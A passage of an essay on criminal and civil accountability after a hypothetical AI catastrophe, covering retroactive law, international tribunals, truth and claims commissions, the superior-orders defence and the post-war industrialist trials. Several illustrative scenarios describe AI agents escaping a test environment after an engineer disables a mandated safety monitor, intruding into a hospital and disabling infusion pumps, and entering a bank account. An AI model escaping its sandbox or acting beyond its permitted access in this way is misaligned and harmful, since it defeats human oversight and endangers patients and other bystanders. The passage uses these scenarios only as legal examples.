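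International law has become stricter since then. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars convicting anyone for an act that was not a crime under national or international law when it was committed, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time. It exempts acts that were criminal under "the general principles of law recognized by the community of nations". This exception was partly meant to protect the Nuremberg trials. The Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Birth of international criminal law* recounts that the UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the trials' principles in December 1946. A prosecutor could argue that legal systems everywhere punish some forms of careless killing, which would support a charge of manslaughter but not a charge of building superintelligence.

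The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws. Since 1798 the Supreme Court has understood this to mean that a legislature can't make past conduct criminal, increase the punishment for it, or reduce the evidence needed to convict. The ban applies only to punishment. In 1980 Congress made companies pay to clean up toxic waste, including waste they had dumped legally years earlier, and the courts have generally upheld that law. An American legislature could therefore make developers pay for some past damage even though it couldn't send them to prison.

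### Have developers had fair notice?

Developers could hardly claim that a catastrophe had surprised them, since they predicted it, but people can know that something is dangerous without having any reason to think it is a crime. Governments have mostly told developers that their work is legal. President Trump favoured light regulation in his 2025 order, and disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 are based on the assumption that building the models is legal. If companies turned out to have lied to legislators to prevent a ban, they would deserve more blame, but building the models would still not have been banned at the time.

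Kreß (2010), in *Nulla poena nullum crimen sine lege*, lists several foundations for the principle, including fairness, democracy, the separation of powers, and protection from arbitrary state power. Even if punishing an executive who had foreseen everything would be fair to him, the democratic reason still applies. Legislatures should decide in advance what is criminal, because governments under pressure after a disaster are likely to define the crime to fit the people they already want to convict.

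Developers do have notice of ordinary criminal law. *The AI X-Risk Lawsuit Waiting to Happen*, written by a non-lawyer, asks whether it is already illegal to build a technology that could kill huge numbers of people if it malfunctioned. It tentatively answers "yes and no", because laws against reckless endangerment and public nuisance exist but seem hard to use. Governments that want the option of wider charges could pass a law now, so that anyone who later broke it would have had plenty of warning.

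### Old crimes in a new court

A new tribunal would avoid most of the retroactivity problem if it tried only acts that were already crimes when they were committed. In a thesis on Nuremberg, Twist criticises lawyers for treating all retroactivity alike. Creating a crime after the act is retroactive, and so is lengthening the sentence for an existing crime. A new court that applies the law and sentences already in force when the accused acted is much less objectionable, because he could have known both.

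Earlier tribunals have worked this way. Sierra Leone's court could apply the country's own laws against arson and the abuse of girls, and Lebanon's applied the Lebanese criminal code. Ukraine's criminal code has made aggressive war a crime since 2001, and the agreement setting up its tribunal cites that provision and the principle that an act can be punished only if it was a crime when committed.

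Suppose the Californian company released its model in March 2027, the blackout came in January 2028, and the tribunal opened in 2032. Prosecutors could charge the chief executive with homicide under German law as it stood when he approved the release. German courts can treat a killing as intentional if the killer saw that someone might die and accepted it. In 2020 Germany's highest criminal court upheld a murder conviction against a man who killed another motorist in an illegal race through central Berlin. An executive who had read his testers' 5% estimate would run some risk of a similar conviction.

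An accused developer would say he had trusted that everything would be all right. If the judges believed him, German law would treat the killings as negligent rather than intentional. The maximum sentence for negligent homicide is five years, even for a single decision that killed 5,000 people. Many survivors would find that outrageous, but the tribunal couldn't raise the maximum afterwards without breaking Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

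The tribunal would also struggle to convict anyone at the other AI companies. Elmore blames the whole industry for racing ahead, but a homicide charge requires a link to particular deaths. If one company's model caused the blackout, prosecutors would have no homicide case against a rival whose model was just as dangerous but played no part in it. To prosecute the whole industry, the tribunal's founders would need to create a new crime that did not depend on deaths, and it could apply only to what developers did after it came into force.

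### Victors' justice

Critics of Nuremberg and Tokyo complained that the winners had judged the losers. A Soviet judge sat at Nuremberg although the Soviet Union had joined Germany in invading Poland, and no Allied commander stood trial for bombing cities. The Nuremberg judges replied that their Charter was "not an arbitrary exercise of power", because it expressed existing international law (quoted in another passage from the Mazal Library). This did not address who should have applied that law. Kelsen thought the victorious countries should have let an impartial court judge their own citizens too.

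An AI disaster would have no military victors, but the governments that set up a tribunal might share the blame for it. Some would have bought the company's models, subsidised its data centres or voted against regulating it, and they would be tempted to put only the company on trial. Many Americans would see a European trial of American executives as part of a trade dispute, and Chinese executives would be just as suspicious of American judges.

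The founders could reduce these problems by giving the tribunal power to try officials as well as executives, and by choosing judges from countries with no stake in the industry. Ukraine's Statute has some useful safeguards. No two judges may come from the same country, an independent panel recommends candidates, and the prosecutor must look for evidence of innocence as thoroughly as for evidence of guilt. The Statute also bars the tribunal from retrying anyone whom a national court has already tried honestly. A similar rule would prevent a new tribunal from retrying an executive whom an American jury had properly acquitted.

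Countries would do better still to agree on the court before anyone knew which company would appear before it. Arinze-Onyia points out that Ukraine's tribunal lacks the kind of prior regional commitment that supported the tribunal that tried Hissène Habré, and may have to earn its legitimacy in other ways. A tribunal improvised after an AI disaster would have the same disadvantage.

Campaigners could hold an unofficial trial without waiting for governments. Opinio Juris' *The Court of the Citizens of the World Ecocide Tribunal* (2026) describes a citizens' court that heard a case about Russia's aggression before the official tribunal existed. The court's fourth sitting heard climate change cases against an individual and five states, including the United States and China. None of them responded, so the court appointed lawyers for them, Opinio Juris reports. Similar hearings on AI could attract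 attention, but a citizens' court can't force a company to produce its internal records.

### Truth commissions and claims commissions

Criminal trials leave out much of what people want to know after a disaster, because judges have to keep to the charges. Civil trials are similarly limited. When Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI reached a jury in 2026, the judge warned the lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported.

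A truth commission can ask broader questions than a court. South Africa's, which began work in 1996, offered amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes under apartheid. It refused most of the roughly 7,000 who applied. An AI commission could make engineers the same offer if they explained how their company had tested the model and which warnings it had ignored. Other companies might be running similar models and would need that information quickly. If the engineers were facing trial, their lawyers would probably tell them to say nothing.

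An offer of amnesty attracts people only if they think they would otherwise be prosecuted and trust that the offer will be honored. Under Ukraine's Statute, an amnesty does not bar prosecution, which makes sense when leaders might pardon themselves or bargain for a pardon. A draft peace plan in 2025 proposed a general amnesty for war crimes. But the same rule would give people no reason to trust a truth commission's offer of amnesty, so governments that wanted both a tribunal and a truth commission would have to say in advance whose amnesty the tribunal would respect. Sierra Leone ran a court and a truth commission at the same time, and in 2003 the court refused to let a prominent defendant testify publicly before the commission.

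A claims commission decides how much compensation victims should receive, and can usually do so faster than thousands of separate lawsuits. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council created one that paid about $52 billion to 1.5 million claimants over three decades, using a share of Iraq's oil revenue. A commission for Ukraine needs thirteen more ratifications before it can start, Interfax-Ukraine reports. The aggression tribunal must hand over any fines and confiscated property for compensation, with priority given to a mechanism for Ukraine's victims.

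After an AI disaster, a commission would probably do more for most victims than a tribunal, because it wouldn't need to arrest anybody or prove what an executive was thinking. It would still need money. The Marshall Islands' tribunal for victims of American nuclear tests awarded more than $2 billion, but its fund started with $150 million and ran out. The affected countries could tax AI sales within their own borders without permission from the United States or China. A 5% levy on $200 billion of annual sales would raise $10 billion a year, so covering $500 billion of damage would take fifty years. If the disaster also led to the pause that Elmore wants, there might be far fewer sales to tax.

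## Does following orders excuse the people who did the work?

Executives may approve the release of a dangerous model, but other people write its code, run its tests and respond to its alarms. If prosecutors charged those people after a disaster, many would say they had only followed their managers' orders. Lawyers call this the defence of superior orders. Soldiers have pleaded it for centuries, and since 1945 it has nearly always failed. It would help an engineer even less, because an engineer can resign. But most of an AI company's staff would not need the defence, because they would have committed no crime.

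### Three rules

The oldest of three competing rules gives the subordinate a full defence. Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote a leading treatise on international law, wrote in 1906 that if soldiers break the laws of war on orders, "the commanders are alone responsible". An army can't fight if its soldiers debate every command, and a soldier who faces a court martial for disobeying and a war crimes trial for obeying has no safe choice. According to Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), people in Oppenheim's time saw soldiers as their commanders' tools, so punishing a soldier would have seemed as ridiculous as punishing a gun.

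The opposite rule allows no defence, though a judge may reduce the sentence. Its supporters argue that nobody can authorise a crime. They also point out that if everyone could blame a superior, only the head of government could be punished, and Hitler was dead by the time of the Nuremberg trials.

Under the third rule, orders are a defence unless they are manifestly illegal, meaning that any ordinary person would see they were unlawful. A soldier may trust his officers about whether a bridge is a lawful target, but not about shooting children. This is fairer to soldiers than the second rule, but courts have to decide what is obvious, and years of propaganda can keep people from seeing that an order is illegal.

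### Two hospital ships

Germany's supreme court, sitting in Leipzig, reached opposite results in two submarine cases in the summer of 1921.

Karl Neumann admitted torpedoing the *Dover Castle*, a British hospital ship, in the Mediterranean in May 1917. The court acquitted him because he had to obey his superiors, according to a Reuter report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) explains that the court also thought he was entitled to regard the sinking as a lawful reprisal, because his superiors had told him the enemy was misusing hospital ships.

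The second ship was the *Llandovery Castle*, which Helmut Patzig's submarine sank off Ireland in June 1918. He suspected it of carrying American airmen but found no evidence when he questioned survivors. He then shelled the lifeboats to hide what he had done. Of the 258 people on board, 24 survived. Patzig had disappeared by the time of the trial, so the court tried Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, the two officers who had stayed on deck with him.

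The judges accepted that subordinates can normally count on an order being lawful, according to long extracts from the judgment on the shipping history site B&C Staff Register. But they found it "perfectly clear to the accused" that killing defenceless people in lifeboats was a crime. They convicted both men as accessories and sentenced them to four years in prison, a lighter sentence than they would otherwise have given, because they recognised that defying a submarine commander took unusual resolve. Both men escaped within weeks, and in 1928 the court annulled the judgment and acquitted them, according to 1914-1918-online's *Leipzig War Crimes Trials* (2016). Later courts nevertheless relied on the 1921 reasoning.

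### Nuremberg and "moral choice"

British and American military manuals gave subordinates a full defence until 1944, when both governments rewrote them. Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, which was written for senior leaders, then adopted the strictest rule. It said that a defendant's having acted on orders "shall not free him from responsibility", but that the judges could consider it "in mitigation of punishment". An American draft would also have let the judges treat orders as a defence. Garraway (1999), in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, recounts that the Soviet negotiator, General Iona Nikitchenko, questioned whether it was proper to speak of major criminals as carrying out someone else's orders.

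The Nuremberg judges read the rule on superior orders a little more leniently. In a passage reproduced by the Mazal Library, they said the "true test" was "whether moral choice was in fact possible". In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission included this test in Principle IV of its Nuremberg Principles, which holds a person responsible for obeying an order "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The Commission didn't define a moral choice. Someone ordered at gunpoint arguably has none, and someone who would only miss a promotion by refusing plainly has one, but the principle gives little help with cases in between.

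An American court at Nuremberg had already faced that problem when it tried the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, SS units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union to murder Jews and others. The indictment listed about one million victims, according to the trial record on Legal Tools, a database of international criminal law. The defendants argued that Hitler's order had left them with no will of their own.

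In Military Tribunal II's *Superior Orders*, the judges answered the defense of following orders by writing that "a soldier is a reasoning agent." They had asked one defendant, Willy Seibert, whether he would shoot his own parents if ordered to. He asked for the night to think about it and said the next morning that he would not. Under further questioning he said he would also refuse to shoot an innocent Jewish couple in front of their children, so by his own account a German officer could disobey.

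The court treated the plea of following orders as a form of duress. A defendant had to have faced a threat that was "imminent, real, and inevitable", and the harm he did could not be out of proportion to the harm he avoided. The plea therefore did not excuse killing an innocent person to escape a few days' confinement. Some defendants said that refusing would have been pointless because their successors would have carried out the killings. The judges answered that nobody knew what a successor would have done, and that if a defendant had refused, "no execution would have taken place that day" (the transcript is in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 9*). They sentenced fourteen men to death. The Americans hanged four of them in 1951 and commuted or reduced the other sentences.

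### Eichmann and Calley

Adolf Eichmann organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he described himself as a minor official who passed on other people's decisions. Under Israeli law, following orders could reduce a sentence but not excuse the crime, and the judges found that he had pursued the killings with enthusiasm. Israel hanged him in 1962. His conviction is relevant to office workers because he worked at a desk, away from the killings.

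The judges also described a manifestly illegal order as one with a warning flying over it "like a black flag". Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* credits the phrase to them, but an Israeli military court had used it earlier, when trying border policemen for the 1956 massacre at Kafr Qasim. The policemen had shot Arab villagers for breaking a curfew, though many of the victims had been at work and hadn't heard about it.

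An American court took a similar approach to the My Lai massacre. In March 1968 Lieutenant William Calley's platoon killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Calley said his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered the killings, but Medina denied it. A military jury convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people. In *United States v. Calley* (1973) his lawyers argued that the jury should have asked whether a person of the "commonest understanding" would have known the order was illegal. The appeal court kept the usual test of whether a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known, and said that either person would have known it was illegal to kill unresisting villagers. Calley's life sentence was eventually cut to ten years, and he spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly under house arrest. A second jury acquitted Medina.

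### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute uses the manifest-illegality rule, but in a narrow form. Under Article 33, an order excuses the accused only if:

- the law obliged the accused to obey whoever gave it;
- the accused didn't realise it was illegal; and
- its illegality was not obvious.

The accused must satisfy all three conditions. Under the article, every order to commit genocide or a crime against humanity is manifestly unlawful, so the defence is useful mainly for war crimes. Garraway, who helped negotiate the treaty, gives the example of a private whose army issues him with bullets that expand in the body. Using them is a war crime, but few privates could tell them from ordinary ammunition, so the real fault lies with whoever issued them.

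That soldier relied on his superiors to know the law, and nobody had threatened him. In *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, Vallini (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of order and argues that neither ever makes a crime lawful. An order can at most help excuse someone who made an honest mistake, acted under duress or, in some cases, obeyed by instinct.

The Court first discussed Article 33 in its 2024 judgment on Al Hassan, who had worked for the Islamist police in Timbuktu. The trial judges said that the defence covers people who commit a crime themselves, but not those who help or contribute to it. Articles of War's symposium convincingly criticises this reading, because a soldier who arranges transport from a distant office may find it harder than one who pulls the trigger to see that he is contributing to a crime. But if later judges follow the ruling, an engineer who helped a government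 customer commit war crimes could not use Article 33.

### Orders and threats

An order tells someone what to do, whereas duress depends on what will happen if he refuses. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint can be excused, even though the robber has no authority over him. A general's order to a captain doesn't amount to duress by itself, despite the general's authority.

Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, could plead both superior orders and duress. In July 1995 his unit shot about 1,200 men and boys from Srebrenica at a farm. He said that when he objected, his commander told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims. By his own estimate he killed about 70 people. He confessed when investigators had little other evidence against him.

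The Yugoslavia tribunal first sentenced Erdemović to ten years. In 1997 its appeal judges decided by three votes to two that duress can never fully excuse a soldier for killing innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. Antonio Cassese, one of the dissenters, thought it unfair to demand that a man die when his death would save nobody. Erdemović pleaded guilty again and received five years. Ceccaroni (2026) calls the tribunal's approach more rigorous than some earlier rulings. The Rome Statute is more lenient. It allows duress as a defence to any crime if the threat was of death or serious injury, the accused acted reasonably to avoid it, and he did not intend to cause a greater harm.

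German defendants claimed for decades that they would have been shot for refusing to kill civilians, and West German courts sometimes believed them. Investigators and historians found no proven case in which the Nazi authorities had executed anyone, or sent him to a concentration camp, for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians. Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a police battalion that was ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, in July 1942. Its commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen of the 500 accepted at once, others dropped out during the day, and he punished none of them.

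Testimony at the Einsatzgruppen trial is consistent with this. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded one of the units, said he had forbidden some unwilling men to take part and sent others back to Germany. Another defendant, Werner Braune, claimed he had seen no way to avoid the order in Russia, but witnesses said he later cancelled his superior's orders in Norway and released hostages, and he was not shot for doing so.

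Men who backed out still risked ridicule, a blocked career or a transfer to the front, and some may sincerely have feared worse. The German military executed more than 15,000 of its own soldiers during the war, mostly for desertion and similar offences. But the threat of death for refusing to murder civilians, which so many defendants described, seems to have been largely a myth.

### Is a manager's instruction an order?

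An employer's instruction is an order in ordinary speech, but it lacks the legal force of a military order. The Orders Project's *Sourcebook* points out that soldiers, unlike civilians, can be prosecuted for disobeying. Article 33 of the Rome Statute mentions civilian superiors, but it requires the accused to have had a *legal* obligation to obey. An engineer who refuses an instruction may lose her job, though Garraway thinks that risk is not enough to meet the requirement. Her employment contract wouldn't meet it either, because courts don't enforce a promise to commit crimes.

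American criminal law gives people who followed orders even less of an excuse. The Model Penal Code has a defence for following orders not known to be unlawful, but only for members of the armed services. Betty Vinson, an accounting manager at the telecoms company WorldCom, thought about resigning but stayed and made false entries in the company's books on her superiors' instructions. She pleaded guilty and in 2005 received five months in prison, although the judge considered her one of the least culpable people in the fraud.

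Some AI staff could lose their right to stay in the country if they lost their jobs. A foreign engineer on an American H-1B work visa usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A judge should consider that risk when sentencing. But it wouldn't amount to duress, because it falls far short of a threat of death or serious injury.

An instruction can still help an engineer by showing what she believed. If her manager tells her that the legal department has approved a test, and she has no reason to doubt him, she may not be reckless to run it, even if he is lying. Her lawyer would argue that she lacked a guilty state of mind, and would not need the defence of superior orders.

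### How much must an engineer know and do?

To convict the engineer of reckless manslaughter, the prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer herself was aware that what she was doing posed a substantial risk to life. As with executives, a general belief that advanced AI might someday kill everyone would be weak evidence of that awareness. A message telling her that the agents she was about to restart had been probing a hospital would be much stronger evidence. Junior staff often know less than their managers about the overall danger, but they may know more about a particular fault because they read the logs.

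An engineer's liability also depends on what she contributed. Suppose 800 people work on a model that later causes a blackout in which people die. No court would convict all of them for helping to build it. Almost none of them would have wanted a blackout, so a charge of aiding a crime would fail. A charge of reckless manslaughter might succeed, but only if the engineer's conduct was closely enough linked to the deaths. An engineer who removed the restriction that kept the model out of power stations probably has such a link, while one who improved its grammar does not.

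The Einsatzgruppen judges acquitted Matthias Graf of the killings because he was a non-commissioned officer who had not commanded a unit, having refused when asked, and could not have stopped what others did. They convicted him only of belonging to a criminal organisation, and released him because he had already spent long enough in custody. No law makes it a crime to belong to an AI company, so an equally minor figure there would face no charge.

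Subordinates can be essential to a crime even if their part in it is small. The Leipzig judges observed that if Dithmar and Boldt had refused, Patzig would have had to give up, because he could not have kept the sinking secret. Vinson's judge made a similar point about the fraud at WorldCom. At an AI company, a manager could replace an ordinary programmer within a day, but would find it harder to go ahead if the only three people who understood the monitoring system refused to switch it off. How hard people are to replace affects how much blame they deserve, and perhaps their sentences. But under criminal law generally, people who could easily be replaced are still guilty if they commit the crime.

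### Can an instruction be manifestly illegal if no law forbids it?

An instruction to train a more capable model is not manifestly illegal where training such models is legal, because "manifestly" only describes how obvious the illegality is. An ordinary person might find the work alarming or immoral, but that does not make it a crime. Dithmar and Boldt could not make this argument, because killing shipwrecked people was already a crime under German and international law.

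Even in otherwise lawful work, some instructions are so plainly unlawful that following orders is no excuse. Nobody needs legal training to recognize that an instruction is unlawful if it is to destroy records that a prosecutor has subpoenaed, or to leave an agent running after it has got into a stranger's bank account.

If a legislature banned training runs above a computing limit, an instruction to exceed it would be illegal, but not always obviously illegal. An engineer who runs one stage on one cluster may have no idea how much computing the whole project uses. Her position would be much like that of Garraway's private with the wrong bullets. The head of the project, who had seen the total, would find it much harder to claim ignorance. A legislature could help by requiring companies to tell their engineers how close each run was to the limit.

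### Switching off the monitor

Imagine a law requires frontier developers to run a monitor that stops any agent trying to leave its test environment. At one company, the monitor keeps interrupting a test the week before a product launch, and a manager tells a senior engineer to disable it. She knows the law requires the monitor, and that agents escaped from a similar test a month earlier. She replies that disabling it is a bad idea, but does so anyway. That night the agents escape and disable a hospital's infusion pumps, and a patient dies.

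The employee may have broken the monitoring law, if it applies to individuals. The earlier escape would help prove manslaughter, though less than a warning about hospitals would. The manager's instruction would not excuse her, because she had no legal duty to obey it, knew it was unlawful, and risked only an awkward week at work by refusing. A court might give her a shorter sentence because of it, and her evidence could help convict the manager.

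In a comparable case, Volkswagen's emissions fraud, an engineer named James Liang helped design software that made diesel cars appear cleaner during official tests. His lawyer said he had been too loyal to his employer. In 2017 an American judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, more than prosecutors had requested.

Her case would be very different if the manager had shown her a forged letter in which the regulator allowed the company to turn the monitor off for a week. She would be closer to Neumann, whose superiors gave him false grounds for thinking an attack was lawful. If she honestly believed the letter, a jury might well acquit her and convict only the manager. But the letter would have given her reason to think only that the test was legal, not that it was safe, so the earlier escape would still count against her.

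### Cleaning the data

A colleague removes duplicate documents from the training data. He has read the public warnings about extinction and finds them worrying. He has nothing to do with tests or safeguards, and he learns of the hospital death from the news.

He has committed no crime, so he needs no defence. His work was lawful and remote from the death, and he knew nothing about the monitor. Others might still think he should have left the company, and he may come to agree, but a criminal court doesn't decide that.

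His position could change quickly. Suppose an engineer tells him that the agents are inside the hospital and asks him to free up some servers so the test can finish. If he agrees, he is knowingly helping a dangerous intrusion continue, and it hardly matters that his usual job is routine.

The harder cases involve people such as the on-call employee who sees an alarm but lets the run continue because a company rule forbids stopping expensive runs without permission. The law seldom punishes people for failing to act, but it can if they had a duty to act, and an on-call employee's job is to respond to alarms. The rule would be strong evidence against whoever wrote it and some evidence that the employee acted in good faith.

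### Where the comparison with soldiers fails

The servicemen in these cases were under military discipline. Dithmar and Boldt were on a submarine in wartime, and Erdemović said he would have been shot if he had refused. AI staff work for private companies and can usually find other jobs, so their claim that they had no choice would be much less convincing.

But the soldiers also knew they were killing people. An engineer who makes a model better at writing software doesn't know whether it will ever hurt anybody, and has good reason to think it will help some people. Governments have told her that the work is legal, and some have subsidised it. So although an AI employee has a weaker excuse than a soldier, a prosecutor would find it much harder to show that she had committed a crime.

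Elmore, more harshly, likens "just following orders" to what she calls the "Anthropic Defense", "the counterfactual made me do it". She says Anthropic's staff blame China or the race between companies for work they would otherwise refuse to do. That sounds like the argument of the Einsatzgruppen defendants who said their successors would have done the killing anyway.

The resemblance is only partial, because those defendants admitted taking part in murders and were trying to excuse them. An engineer who says that a careful company makes the whole industry safer is arguing that the risk was justified, and recklessness requires an unjustified risk. That argument may be wrong, but a court would have to consider it. It is much stronger for someone who builds safeguards than for someone who removes them. The engineer who disabled the monitor could hardly claim she was protecting the public from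 a less careful rival.

### Reporting, refusing and resigning

Employees who refuse an illegal order have some legal protection. Californian law forbids companies from punishing workers who refuse to take part in breaking the law or who report suspected violations to the authorities. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980) the state's supreme court let an employee sue the oil company he said had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The engineer in the example could rely on the same rules if the company fired her for leaving the monitor on.

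California's frontier AI law, SB 53, adds protection for some staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. But the added protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as those who clean data, would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

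A company can normally dismiss an engineer who refuses lawful work, such as helping to train the next model, because she thinks it is too dangerous. Leaving can be expensive too. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in 2024 after reporters exposed it.

Even so, Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 makes it harder for other staff to say they had no alternative. WLRN reports that Florida's request for an order against OpenAI cites his words, so a resignation can also become evidence against a company. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic, so staff could also speak out without leaving. A defence lawyer could reply that well-known researchers easily find new jobs and sympathetic reporters, whereas a junior contractor might find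 neither.

Resigning doesn't erase liability for what someone has already done. The law doesn't usually require an engineer to resign, because she can refuse an illegal task and keep doing the rest of her job. But objecting isn't enough if she then obeys. The Einsatzgruppen judges said that a defendant who had only "mentally" rebelled could not rely on his orders. An engineer who wrote that disabling a safety monitor was a bad idea, and then disabled it, would give prosecutors written evidence that she understood the danger.

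## What happened to the industrialists and suppliers who were tried?

Owners and directors usually decide for themselves what to sell and to whom, whereas engineers can say that a manager told them what to do. After the Second World War, British and American courts tried businessmen who had supplied the Nazi government or used its slave labourers. More recently, courts have heard cases against companies and traders accused of helping violent governments and armed groups. The verdicts depended mostly on what the defendants knew and how freely they had acted.

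### One gas, two verdicts

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg pest-control firm that sold Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice. His customers included the SS, which ran the concentration camps and used the gas to murder people at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The charge, according to the official report, *The Zyklon B Case*, was that they had supplied gas used to exterminate Allied nationals "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used".

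Selling Zyklon B was not a crime in itself, because the gas had a legitimate use in killing lice, and the camps were full of them. The court therefore had to be sure that the accused knew about the killings, and also that the gas had killed Allied nationals and had come from Tesch's firm. The firm's role was fairly easy to prove. Tesch said in his sworn *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch* that his firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe.

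Proving that Tesch knew about the killings was harder. A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in 1942 he had read a travel report in which Tesch described advising army leaders to kill Jews the way his firm killed vermin. Sehm had made a note of it, but burned the note the next day. A typist said Tesch had told her about the gassing of human beings and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of this.

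Nobody produced direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew. But he ran the firm while Tesch was travelling, which was as many as 200 days a year, and earned a commission on its profits. The prosecutor argued that such competent businessmen must have understood why Auschwitz was taking nearly two tons of Zyklon B a month by early 1944. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged them. It acquitted Drosihn after the judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, said that knowledge could not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries.

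Two years later, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted other businessmen on charges involving the same gas. The chemical company IG Farben owned 42.5% of Degesch, which distributed Zyklon B, and three of the Farben executives on trial sat on the Degesch board. The judges reasoned that large shipments to the camps did not prove the executives knew about the murders, because crowded camps needed insecticide. The board had seldom met, and its reports contained little detail. Degesch's manager, Gerhard Peters, testified that in 1943 an SS officer named Kurt Gerstein told him about the killings and said he would be put to death if he repeated it. Peters said he had kept the secret.

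The American reasoning is more careful, and it makes Weinbacher's conviction look weak. It would also protect an AI executive whose sales figures showed only that a foreign police force was buying a lot of software. A memo explaining that the police wanted the software to find dissidents for torture would be very different evidence.

The Farben judges also acquitted executives whose company had supplied typhus drugs to SS doctors, who tested the drugs on prisoners they had deliberately infected. One reason was that Farben stopped sending the drugs as soon as it suspected the doctors of wrongdoing. An AI company that cuts off a suspicious customer would similarly have good evidence that it never meant to help the customer do harm.

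### Slave labour and the plea of necessity

Most of the evidence in the American trials of industrialists concerned forced labour and stolen factories. The German government had deported millions of foreigners and assigned many of them, along with prisoners of war and concentration-camp inmates, to private companies. The prosecutors accused the industrialists of taking part in that programme and of plundering occupied countries. They also charged the Krupp and Farben executives with crimes against peace, but the judges acquitted them all of that charge. One Farben judge, in an opinion reproduced by the Mazal Library, reluctantly agreed that the individual executives were not guilty of it, however much the company had helped to make the war possible.

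| Trial | Convicted | Acquitted | Sentences | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch (1946) | 2 | 1 | Death | None; both hanged |
| Flick (1947) | 3 | 3 | 2½ to 7 years | Flick left prison in 1950 |
| IG Farben (1948) | 13 | 10 | 1½ to 8 years | All free by 1951 |
| Krupp (1948) | 11 | 1 | Almost 3 to 12 years | Krupp left prison in 1951 |

The industrialists pleaded necessity. They said the government set their production quotas, supplied the workers and treated refusal as sabotage. The judges in the trial of the steel magnate Friedrich Flick took their definition of necessity from an American textbook. Under that definition, according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals, Volume IX* (1949), the accused must have acted to avoid a serious and irreparable evil, had no other adequate means of escape, and responded in proportion to the evil.

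The judges accepted the plea from four of the six defendants, because the secret police were always ready to punish anyone who obstructed the programme. They rejected it for Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger production quota for railway freight cars and helped obtain Russian prisoners to build them. Both men had acted voluntarily, to keep the factory running near full capacity.

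The Farben judges also accepted that refusing could bring severe punishment, and they applied much the same rule. They convicted five executives of slave-labour crimes, mainly over a plant the company had chosen to build near Auschwitz, where thousands of prisoners died. Judge Paul Hebert thought his colleagues had been too generous, and wrote in a separate opinion, also in the Mazal Library, that government compulsion could reduce a sentence but not excuse the crime.

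The judges who tried the twelve defendants in *United States v Krupp* were stricter. They found that Alfried Krupp, who owned the arms and steel company, and his managers had wanted the workers and had not needed coercing. If they had refused, Krupp might at worst have lost control of his factories, and the managers might have lost their jobs. The judges did not think that this risk justified sacrificing people who had no choice.

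An AI company that blamed competition for its conduct would have a weaker defence than the Krupp managers, because it would normally risk losing only customers, investors and staff. Its case would be closer to that of the four Flick defendants whose defence succeeded if a government ordered it to train a dangerous model and threatened to imprison its directors for refusing. Even then, the directors would lose the defence if they had lobbied for the order.

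### Early release

Few of the convicted industrialists served their full sentences. Flick left prison in 1950 and became one of the richest men in West Germany. In early 1951 the American High Commissioner, John McCloy, freed Krupp less than three years into his twelve-year sentence and returned the property the judges had ordered him to forfeit. In 1956 Fritz ter Meer, whom the Farben judges had convicted over Auschwitz, became chairman of the supervisory board of Bayer, one of the companies created from IG Farben.

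By then the United States wanted West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union. McCloy denied that politics had influenced him, and he had reasons for leniency, including that no other Nuremberg defendant had lost all his property. But a government that depends on an industry will be tempted to forgive the people who run it. After an AI disaster, governments might most want to hire the engineers and executives who understood the failed system best.

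### Frans van Anraat

Van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold chemicals to Saddam Hussein's Iraq in the 1980s. They included 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, according to JURIST's *European rights court rejects appeal of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2010). Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas, but textile firms also use it, so his case again depended on what he knew.

In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes, finding that he had known the chemicals would be used to make poison gas. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because, as the Taipei Times (2005) reported, the prosecutors could not prove he knew Iraq would use the gas for genocide.

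Van Anraat received 15 years in prison. The appeal judges increased this to 17, partly because he had supplied Iraq repeatedly out of greed, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it to 16½ (DutchNews' *High court confirms Iraq chemicals sentence* (2009)). He then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the Netherlands could not convict him as an accomplice when it had no jurisdiction over the Iraqi leaders who had used the gas. That court rejected his complaint in 2010, so a supplier can go to prison even if the country that convicts him cannot try his customer.

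### Lafarge in Syria

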